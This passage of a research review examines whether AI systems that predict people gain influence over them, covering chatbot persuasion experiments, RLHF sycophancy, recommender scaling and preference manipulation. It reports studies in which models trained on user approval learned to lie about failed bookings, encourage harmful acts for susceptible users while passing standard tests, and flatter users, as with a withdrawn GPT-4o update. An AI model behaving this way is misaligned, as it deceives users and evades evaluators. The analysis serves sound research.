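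Using another language model as the listener doesn't solve this. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had one model judge, for example, whether a sentence was sarcastic, then showed it another model's opposing answer and explanation. The listeners often stopped giving their first answer altogether, even when they had given it almost every time on their own. By contrast, people in Hackenburg's experiments typically moved by less than a tenth of the scale. Among the models, the outcome varied nearly twice as much with the listener as with the speaker. Larger models persuaded better when speaker and listener were copies of the same model, but their advantage disappeared when the two were different.

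When the listener is a model, its capability can also affect the result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can be persuaded by one side's case without being able to judge it. If the model hears both sides, it has to recognise which argument is stronger, and a weak model may find them equally convincing. A weak model could therefore seem easy to persuade in one test and hard to persuade in another, even if the arguments in both would persuade a person equally well.

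## What does training a language model on people's reactions add to its influence?

The open models that Hackenburg's team compared for size had been trained to hold a conversation, but not in which arguments persuade people. The team's first conversation experiment produced data that could teach a model this. It recorded tens of thousands of dialogues and how far each person's opinion had moved. The team used these records in two ways in later experiments.

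In one method, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate 9,270 successful dialogues. To select them, they excluded the dialogues of the weakest models and predicted each remaining person's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue and details such as age and party. They then drew the 9,270 from the quarter of dialogues in which the person's final opinion was furthest above the prediction.

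The other method was to train a reward model. The team fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 dialogues, cut off at various points, to predict how persuasive each would be by its end. To keep it from overfitting, they also trained it to predict the person's next reply and whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs up. During a live conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

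Choosing replies this way is not end-to-end training, because the reward model's scores did not change the parameters of the model that wrote them. The reward model learned from people's reactions, but it only selected among 12 replies that the other model might have given anyway. If all 12 were equally weak, selecting among them would not help.

### Choosing worked and copying did not

The team tried both methods on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of nearly a third. Copying added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Combining the two methods gave no extra benefit.

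One likely reason is that a model trained only on successes can't learn what separates them from failures. Some people in the successful dialogues would have changed their minds whatever the model wrote, and the fine-tuned model imitated those dialogues too. The reward model was trained on both successes and failures.

With the reward model's help, the 8-billion-parameter Llama went from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much training compute. They conclude that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models. However, the reward model that chose among the small model's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. Anyone repeating this would need access to a capable model for scoring, and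 tens of thousands of conversations with known results.

Commercial models gained less from the reward model, which made no difference to them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The team suspects this is because heavily post-trained models write 12 rather similar replies, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. The reward model also chose only among replies that followed the same instructions. The gains might have been larger if it could have switched strategy, for example from telling stories to citing evidence.

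These results are evidence that predicting people's reactions can give a system more influence over them. But the reward model learned only to predict which messages move opinion, and a system could be good at forecasting what people do without being able to do this.

### The cost in accuracy

To check the models' accuracy, the team also had GPT-4o, with access to web search, rate each factual claim from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as accurate. The ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

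| What changed | Models | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues | Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| OpenAI's own changes, August 2024 to March 2025 | GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The two changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personal information had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. About 30 per cent of the claims generated with this combination were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

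The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the team told the largest Llama model that it could make up evidence, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and it became, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the team had accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of packing in as many facts as possible.

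The number of factual claims doesn't fully explain the reward model's success either. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. When the team compared rhetorical strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rate may differ for replies that a reward model picked, but it seems likely that the choice of claims, or how the models phrased them, mattered too.

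The reward model had learned to predict only how persuasive a reply would be, so replies could become less accurate without affecting their scores. A campaign that trained a chatbot this way and never checked its claims could mislead voters without intending to.

### A change worth 160 times the compute

The two versions of GPT-4o allow a rough comparison between post-training and size. Epoch AI gives both the same estimate of training compute, yet in a direct comparison the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive. Across all the models in the scaling study, ten times the compute went with 1.59 more points. The number of tenfold increases that would produce the same gain is therefore

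3.50 / 1.59 ≈ 2.2

and 10^2.2 is about 160. By this reckoning, whatever OpenAI did to GPT-4o in those seven months made it as much more persuasive as training it with 160 times the compute would have.

That figure depends on the two versions having had the same original training, which OpenAI has not confirmed. It also depends on the straight line holding well beyond the data, since 160 times GPT-4o's compute is about 13 times the estimate for Grok-3, the largest model in the study. If the gains from scale level off before then, no amount of compute would match the change. The slope is uncertain too, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.07 to 2.13 points, so the equivalent increase in compute could be anywhere from about 44 to 1,900 times. The calculation also leaves out the compute OpenAI spent on post-training, which could have been considerable.

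Even 44 is a large number, so the general conclusion still holds. For models of the size companies now build, a change in post-training can matter more than any increase in scale the companies could soon afford. OpenAI has not published enough detail about what it changed between the two versions to show whether training on people's reactions caused the improvement.

### How ratings can reward flattery

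Companies seldom know whether a chatbot has changed someone's beliefs, but they can collect large amounts of data on what people approve of, through ratings and choices between two answers. Training on approval can reward telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, even though it doesn't reward persuasion as such. Sycophancy can make people more confident in something false or more willing to do something unwise.

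Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias among raters can become a large one in a model. Suppose that a user states something false, and that the model can either agree or correct it. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, using this formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

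If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time, its reward comes out 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards answers with higher rewards. In the idealised case,

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pushes for reward, as opposed to keeping the model close to what it was. Say the original model agrees with the false statement 20 per cent of the time. With β at 1, that rises to 23 per cent. With β at 10, it rises to 65 per cent, although the raters' preference is still only 55 to 45. Generating many answers and choosing the one with the highest reward can have a similar effect.

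The formula also shows when this won't happen. If raters favour corrections, harder training makes the model more truthful. If the original model never agrees with the false statement, training has no agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

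Human raters seem to be only mildly biased toward agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

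The preference for agreeable answers also depended on who was choosing. When users made moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Paid annotators in five countries, working on a project about diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do when they click on a thumbs up, produce more sycophantic models because they reward answers that reflect their misconceptions.

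Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their findings weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That is a fair reading of their data, but they did not train any models on these choices, and the arithmetic above shows that even a weak preference can be enough to produce flattery if training optimizes for it strongly.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. The same team had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and some of the criteria rewarded answers for validating the user's views. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on criteria that emphasised each of 20 values, and separately on criteria that emphasised the opposite. Models trained on the first kind agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent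 for the second. The gap was small even though the team had picked the values most likely to produce one.

### Optimising for a thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might learn if a developer trained it almost entirely on users' approval. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and gave the feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated ones. Unlike in Hackenburg's experiments, the feedback changed the model itself.

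In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users gave the model poor ratings when it admitted the problem, and it soon learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs or steal, and rewarded the model for providing it. The model learned to encourage them and to offer practical advice.

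Real people would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated this second test with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent of users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Many of these users' descriptions implied that they were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint. Training on approval had therefore taught the model to distinguish between kinds of people, although nobody had designed a feature for that purpose.

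Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking test, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by bringing up bad weather at the destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. After the training in which 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model's scores on these tests were the same as at the start.

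Williams and colleagues used no real people, and their simulated users were easier to exploit than most real ones would be. They also call one of their four settings unrealistic. But they cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which training on ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. The results from Williams and colleagues show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would produce the same behaviour in a commercial product. They found the same problems in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour isn't limited to one small model. They did not establish whether larger models learn it more readily.

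### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder form of this happened with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was newer than both versions used in the persuasion experiments. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

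The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. After seeing how the released model behaved, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

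The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, which is what the training had rewarded. An independent measure, such as whether the model corrected users who were wrong, might have revealed it.

This is the best evidence that training on approval can go wrong outside the laboratory, in a product that some 500 million people were using each week. But OpenAI published no figures on how much more sycophantic the model had become, or on whether it changed what anyone believed or did. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI says users' saved memories made the problem worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar when they gave 14 models a short profile of an imaginary user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose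 by 7 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 in Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for changing its users slowly. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve. They tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show any such effect.

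### Are larger models more sycophantic?

Early research by Perez and others (2022) and Wei and others (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, suggested that sycophancy tends to rise with model size. This seemed to fit the worry, since a larger model should be better at working out what its user wants to hear.

Later results are mixed. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested models under pressure from a user over several turns. Larger models kept their position for longer and changed it less often, as did models trained to reason before answering. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) tested models that take in both pictures and text. Most became more sycophantic overall as their size increased, though most also became less likely to defer to a supposed authority. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a question changed the answer.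 A model with 70 billion parameters was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion varied widely.

These findings may be compatible because a larger model is probably better both at predicting what the user would like to hear and at producing the right answer. Its post-training then affects which of the two it gives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results for commercial models are consistent with this explanation. Without any user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent across the models, so a capable model need not be sycophantic.

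Findings on the effects of post-training are more consistent than those on the effects of size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which greater size and training to follow instructions both made models more sycophantic. It also cites the 2025 multi-turn tests of 17 models, in which post-training also increased sycophancy but greater size helped models resist it.

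The amount of preference data may matter more than the number of parameters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and sycophancy increased with the number of pairs. It took at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to reach the same level as the full dataset, so a developer could remove more than 70 per cent of the data without changing the level of sycophancy. The cause seems to be spread thinly across the dataset, so deleting a few bad examples would not remove it.

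## What happens when recommendation and advertising systems are enlarged and trained end to end?

For about a decade, social networks and online shops have trained neural networks on what people clicked, watched and bought, and have used the predictions to choose what to show them next. Training chatbots on thumbs up and thumbs down is a more recent example of learning from users' responses. Companies can test a new version of a recommender system by giving it to a random sample of users for a few weeks and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Research on chatbots has very little field evidence of this kind.

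The companies also run and report these tests themselves. They usually publish a percentage change without the underlying numbers, sometimes without naming the metric, and they have little reason to publicise failed upgrades. Their figures are more useful as examples of successful upgrades than as estimates of the typical effect.

### From hand-made features to a record of actions

The older design for recommendation systems works in stages. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes one algorithm that picks a small set of candidates from the whole collection, a second that scores and sorts them, and a third that may reorder the best ones according to how they look side by side. The scoring network uses features that engineers designed, such as the languages a person speaks, the creators they follow and how often they have clicked on videos about a given topic.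 Hundreds of people spent several years refining Meta's version.

In 2024 a team at Meta replaced most of those features with a record of what each person saw and did, in order:

video 1, watched to the end, video 2, skipped, video 3, ?

HSTU, the network in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024), predicts the missing action much as a language model predicts the next token. To rank candidates, it puts each one in the place of video 3 and compares the predictions. A similar network finds the candidates by predicting which item the person will engage with next. Neither network receives the person's click rate on cooking videos, so if that number would help, the network has to compute something equivalent from the record.

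Comparing HSTU with the older design is close to the natural test of end-to-end training. The table gives each system's normalised entropy, which is its loss divided by the loss of a model that always predicts the average rate. A score of 1 means the system has learned nothing about individuals, and lower is better. "Engagement" covers actions such as likes, and "consumption" covers actions such as finishing a video.

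| System | Engagement | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, all features | 0.4982 | 0.7842 |
| Older design, only the features HSTU uses | 0.5053 | 0.7925 |
| HSTU | 0.4845 | 0.7645 |

The older design got worse without its hand-made features, but HSTU outperformed both versions of it without using those features. HSTU must have extracted at least as much from the raw record as the engineers had put in by hand. But it also did up to 285 times as much arithmetic, so the table alone can't show that end-to-end training caused the improvement.

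With little compute, the older design could outperform the new one because of its hand-made features. But as Zhai and colleagues enlarged both designs and added compute, the older one stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, while the new one kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. Hand-made features therefore seem to help most when compute is scarce. This supports the idea that end-to-end training captures regularities in behaviour that designers missed, although the team didn't identify any.

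### How large is a trillion-parameter recommender?

These parameter counts are not comparable with those of language models. A recommender stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each item, such as a video, creator or product. With ten billion items and 512 numbers for each, the embeddings alone contain about five trillion parameters. To make one prediction, the system looks up only a few thousand embeddings and feeds them through a network with far fewer parameters.

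Training compute is a fairer measure. The largest HSTU models used about as much in a year as GPT-3 did in total. Zhai and colleagues fitted this curve to the ranking results, where C is the training compute per day in units of 10¹⁵ operations:

normalised entropy = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln(C)

Ten times the compute lowers the error by 0.012. It also makes the item a person goes on to choose 4.5 percentage points more likely to be among the network's first 100 candidates. The team calls the relationship a power law, but the printed formula subtracts the same amount from the error for every tenfold increase in compute, so it can't hold indefinitely.

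In live tests, the new ranking model raised the main engagement metric by 12.4 per cent and the main consumption metric by 4.4 per cent. The tests assigned ordinary users at random, so the results are good evidence that a better predictor of behaviour can change behaviour outside the laboratory. Recommendation is a favourable case for turning prediction into influence, because a recommender learns to predict how a person will respond to each thing it could show them, which is close to the information needed to influence them.

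Even here, the improvement in prediction was a poor guide to the size of the effect. Zhai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that lowering normalised entropy, a measure of prediction error, by 0.001 generally improves headline metrics by about 0.5 per cent. By that rule, engagement should have risen by about 7 per cent and consumption by about 10 per cent, but engagement rose by nearly twice as much as expected and consumption by less than half the expected amount.

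Meta has since replaced HSTU with a more efficient successor, described in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026). The new version processes up to 16,000 of a person's past actions. The team lengthened the history from about 3,000 actions to 16,000 and increased the number of layers from 14 to 18. This took about five times the training compute and reduced the error on the consumption task by 0.78 per cent. The team regards even a 0.05 per cent reduction as significant.

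In 30-day tests, Ding and colleagues' model raised consumption by 4.1 per cent over the original HSTU, and three kinds of engagement by 2.3 to 8.2 per cent. The two "top-line" metrics, a category that includes visits and daily users, rose by only 0.22 and 0.04 per cent. People apparently did more on each visit without coming back much more often. The model differed from HSTU in design as well as scale, so the tests don't isolate the effect of size.

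### One model for the whole job

HSTU still used separate networks to find candidates and to rank them. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, merged the two. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version increased watch time by 1.6 per cent in a test on the company's main app.

OneRec gives each video three codes, from broad to fine, based on what the video contains and who watches it. To recommend videos, the network generates codes one after another, as a language model generates words, and the system looks up the matching videos. The network's inputs are the person's age and gender, the last 20 videos they saw, 256 videos they responded to strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos.

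According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou's old recommendation system was designed to meet hundreds of goals for viewers, creators and the platform. These goals affected recommendations at different stages and often conflicted. OneRec is a single network, so Kuaishou can train it directly for the final result. Ought predicted this pressure towards end-to-end training. Cost adds to the pressure, since OneRec costs about a tenth as much to run as the old system.

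The report also separates the effect of merging the stages from that of choosing videos with a reward model. The table shows the report's first OneRec results alongside those of two later systems.

| System | What the company measured | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec, no selection by reward model | Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| OneRec, with selection by reward model | Time in the app | +0.54% | +1.24% |
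| OneRec-V2 | Time in the app | +0.47% | +0.74% |
| OneLive, for live streams | Watch time | +0.58% | +0.41% |

Replacing the whole chain of stages with one network barely changed how long people stayed in the app. Nearly all of the gain came from generating several options and using a reward model to choose among them. Hackenburg's team found much the same with chatbots, which became more persuasive when a reward model chose among their replies. The effects are also small in absolute terms. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, 0.54 per cent is about 19 seconds more each day, though across hundreds of millions of users that adds up to a great deal of time.

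Kuaishou has tested larger versions too. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes networks with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters whose loss closely followed a scaling law. In *OneLive* (2026), which applies the approach to live streams, loss also fell as the networks grew, but by less and less. The company deployed a network with only 80 million parameters because of the constraints of running it in production. A scaling curve measured offline is therefore a poor guide to the size of the network that people encounter.

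Google has instead started with language models. *PLUM* (2025) describes a scaling study that trained Gemini models of four sizes, with 110 million to 3 billion parameters active at a time, on a week of YouTube data to recommend videos. A recommender built this way could draw on both what people have written and what they have watched.

### More purchases, or better guesses about who will buy?

Advertising is the most direct way to make money from influencing people. Meta's largest advertising model, GEM, learns from people's activity on both ads and ordinary posts. Meta uses GEM to train the hundreds of smaller models that choose most ads, partly by having them learn to reproduce GEM's predictions. Meta (2025) credits GEM's launch with 5 per cent more conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) on Instagram and 3 per cent more in the Facebook feed in the second quarter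 of 2025.

Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM, like HSTU, is mostly embeddings, with trillions of parameters in them and billions in the rest of the network. Meta quadrupled GEM's training compute in a year. In late 2025, it also launched a separate model with about a trillion parameters on Instagram. Meta (2026) says this model raised conversions by 3 per cent and the click rate by 5 per cent among targeted users.

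The most detailed account of scaling is Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026). One network processes thousands of a person's clicks, views and purchases and compresses them into a list of numbers. It receives no information about any particular ad, so the list is a general-purpose description of that person, which Meta stores and reuses. A second, faster network combines the list with recent activity and the available ads. Accuracy improved by a similar amount each time compute grew by the same factor, and Meta sees no sign of this levelling off. The network also learned more from a mixture of views, clicks and purchases than from a single kind of action.

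This system and "broader" improvements have together raised conversions by 6 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent on Facebook. These figures may overlap with the earlier ones, so adding them up could count some gains twice. Meta kept two stages because the large network would be too slow to run for every ad, which shows that a system can be scaled up without being a single network trained end to end.

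More conversions do not necessarily mean more influence. Suppose Ann has a 10 per cent chance of buying a pair of shoes without seeing an ad and a 10.5 per cent chance after seeing it, while Ben's chance rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. A system that predicts who will buy after seeing the ad will show it to Ann. If 100 people like her saw the ad, 10.5 would buy the shoes on average, but the ad would cause only 0.5 of those purchases. If 100 people like Ben saw it, only 3 would buy the shoes on average, but the ad would cause 2 of those purchases.

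If a company counts every purchase that follows an ad, a larger network could raise the total just by getting better at finding people like Ann. To measure influence, the company would have to compare all purchases, including those by people who saw no ad. Watch time has less of this problem because people can't watch a video the app never shows them, though they might have spent the time on another one.

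### When changing someone's tastes pays

So far, the recommender has treated people's tastes as fixed, but it may get more clicks by changing them. Suppose it can show someone one of two kinds of video every day for ten days. Kind A gets 0.5 clicks a day. Kind B gets only 0.2 on the first day, but the person develops a taste for it, and it gets 0.8 on every later day.

A: 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks

B: 0.2 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.4 clicks

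A system trained to maximize today's clicks will show A. One trained on the ten-day total will show B, if it has learned how people's tastes respond. B catches up on the second day and leads from the third. The change in taste doesn't have to be large, since B would still have the higher ten-day total if each later day earned only 0.54 clicks.

The total doesn't measure whether the change was good for the person. B could be jazz, which many people need time to enjoy, or videos that make the person steadily angrier. Training on clicks does not reward a system for treating these differently.

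Most of the networks described above do not train on long-run totals. HSTU learns to predict actions that people have already taken, which its predictions cannot change. The incentive to influence people can still come from the company, which keeps whichever version does best in a live test. In the example, a one-day test would favour the recommender that shows A, while a ten-day test would favour the one that shows B. Ding's tests lasted 30 days. Kuaishou also trains OneRec with reinforcement learning and reports gains in a measure of how users behave over seven days.

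Zhai and colleagues hope that networks like HSTU will reduce clickbait and fake news by connecting what people see today with how they fare later. That is plausible if people eventually abandon a service that wastes their time. But this approach, like OpenAI's plan to train ChatGPT for long-term satisfaction, could also reward slow changes that people never notice.

Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan proposed a remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Before launching a recommender, the company would train a model of its users on past interactions to forecast how the recommender would change their preferences. It would then penalise the recommender for any forecast changes outside a range it considers safe, such as the changes that would happen without the recommender's influence. In the example, a penalty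 of more than 2.4 clicks on B would make A the better choice.

In simulations, the user model predicted how preferences would respond to new recommenders, and recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour while still attracting engagement. The method requires someone to decide which preference changes are safe, and nobody can observe how a heavy user's tastes would have developed without recommendations. It also relies on a good model of how people's preferences change, and improving that model would make it more useful to a company that left out the penalty.

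### Understanding people or exploiting them

A recommender may get more clicks because it better predicts what its users like or because it exploits a weakness in how they choose. Zhu, Qin and colleagues tried to tell these apart with simulated users. They first showed each user every item on its own and recorded the ones the user was most likely to click as that user's favourites. They then let recommenders choose the items and measured the click rate and the share of clicks that went to favourites. If the click rate rose while the share going to favourites fell, they called it manipulation.

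One of their experiments uses a classic trick, the decoy. A traveller can choose a fast, expensive option or a slow, cheap one, and slightly prefers the fast one. The recommender adds a third option that is even slower than the slow one and more expensive, which makes the slow one look good by comparison. Placing the slow option and its decoy at the top of the list raised the click rate from 25.6 to 26.4 per cent, which the company would see as a small improvement, but cut the fast option's share of clicks from 50 to 24 per cent.

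Zhu and colleagues then compared algorithms trained on different mixtures of clean and manipulative data. An algorithm that considered the whole list at once learned the decoy trick more readily than one that scored each item separately. In another experiment, which modelled users on real search logs, the same algorithm sent the largest share of clicks to favourites when its training data was clean. They conclude that algorithms with more modelling power are more sensitive to manipulation in their training data.

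They use "modelling power" to mean how much information an algorithm uses, and they did not vary the number of parameters, so their finding is not evidence that larger networks manipulate more. It is still relevant to the newer recommenders, which read far longer histories than the older ones did. Those systems also learn from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations. If an earlier version happened to use something like the decoy, the results will be in its successor's training data.

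A third experiment resembles the ten-day example. Simulated users saw one item at a time for up to 20 rounds, and their interests shifted with what they saw. One strategy always followed the user's initial interests, while another planned ahead to get the most clicks overall. Two networks learned from an equal mixture of data from both strategies.

| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites |
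|---|---|---|
| Follows initial interests | 36.3% | 66.9% |
| Network that ignores recent clicks | 37.3% | 52.8% |
| Network that reads recent clicks | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Plans ahead | 38.6% | 28.0% |

The planner got fewer clicks than the first strategy for nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards. The network that read recent clicks ended up close to the planner, though its developers trained it only to predict clicks. So a system can acquire some of a long-term planner's behaviour by learning from that planner's records.

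It is debatable whether this is manipulation. In the simulation, users stay longer when the items are better, and the planner succeeds by steering them towards higher-quality topics. The measure treats any move away from a user's initial favourites as a loss, so a user whose taste had improved would count as manipulated.

The effects were also much smaller when the users came from real search logs. With these users, the list-reading algorithm had a click rate of 20.3 per cent, compared with 20.1 for the simpler one, and a favourites' share of 72.9 per cent, compared with 74.7. A third algorithm had the lowest favourites' share of the three but did not get the most clicks. According to the 2022 abstract, a high click rate "does not mean" a better understanding of what users initially preferred. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), the journal version, changes this to "does not necessarily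 mean", which fits the results better.

Even a perfect model of users' behaviour might not help them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but listens for longer when a favourite singer comes on. They decide deliberately whether to start listening, but how long they continue depends on impulse. An algorithm that maximises listening time will play the singer, however well it models both kinds of decision.

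The listener can push back by refusing to play the singer. If the singer holds their attention for 40 minutes and calm music holds it for 20, they have to refuse the singer more than half the time before calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm. Each refusal leaves them worse off now and benefits them only later. Shirali proves that people who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm this way, while the algorithm steers those who don't. A button that let people signal their disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click, would greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look. The result is purely theoretical, but it shows how engagement could rise without anyone's tastes changing or anyone being better off.

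### Do recommended feeds change attitudes?

People could click and watch more without changing their beliefs, so to find out whether feeds change attitudes, researchers have to ask people about their attitudes directly. Two large field experiments did this and found different results. Both compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, so neither shows what further effect a larger algorithm would have.

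During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to switch a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithm had affected their behaviour. But the switch did not significantly change how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

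In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues describe a seven-week experiment they ran on X in 2023. Once again, switching people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one made little difference to their views. But switching people the other way increased their engagement and moved their opinions on several current issues in a conservative direction. It did not significantly change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other side.

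The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. The researchers suggest this explains the asymmetry. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss influence the algorithm has already had.

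## Does knowing a person better give a model more influence over that person?

Records of behaviour show what people did, but rarely what they would have done if someone had treated them differently. Suppose a gym has 100 regulars, who each have a 90 per cent chance of coming in a given week whether or not the gym's app reminds them. It also has 100 lapsed members, who each have a 10 per cent chance of coming without a reminder and a 20 per cent chance with one. The app reminds 90 of the lapsed members and 10 of the regulars. On average, 27 of the 100 people it reminds come to the gym that week, compared with 82 of the 100 it doesn't remind.

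A model that learned only these two figures would make accurate predictions for as long as the app kept to its habits. Anyone who took them for effects would conclude that reminders keep people away. In fact, 55 per cent of members would come if the app reminded everyone, and 50 per cent if it reminded no one. Statisticians use "do" to mark the difference:

P(visit | reminder) = 27%

P(visit | do(reminder)) = 55%

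If y is what a person does, x is what a system knows about them and a is the system's action, then prediction requires P(y | x), while influence requires knowing how P(y | do(a), x) changes with a. Here, do(a) means that someone intervenes to send the reminder, regardless of who the member is. Knowing more about the person can help a system estimate the reminder's effect. Once x includes whether a member has lapsed, the same records correctly show that a reminder does nothing for regulars and adds 10 points for lapsed members.

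Sending messages at random avoids the gym's problem, but a model trained on the results may still fail to learn the messages' effects. Suppose people's opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, and a message sent to a random half of them moves each reader by 6 points. The message then accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in opinions. A model trained to predict those opinions could ignore the message and lose almost no accuracy, even though a persuader wants to know only the message's effect.

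### Can models forecast the effects of interventions?

Language models have become fairly good at forecasting the average effects of interventions. Early evidence came from *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), which compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

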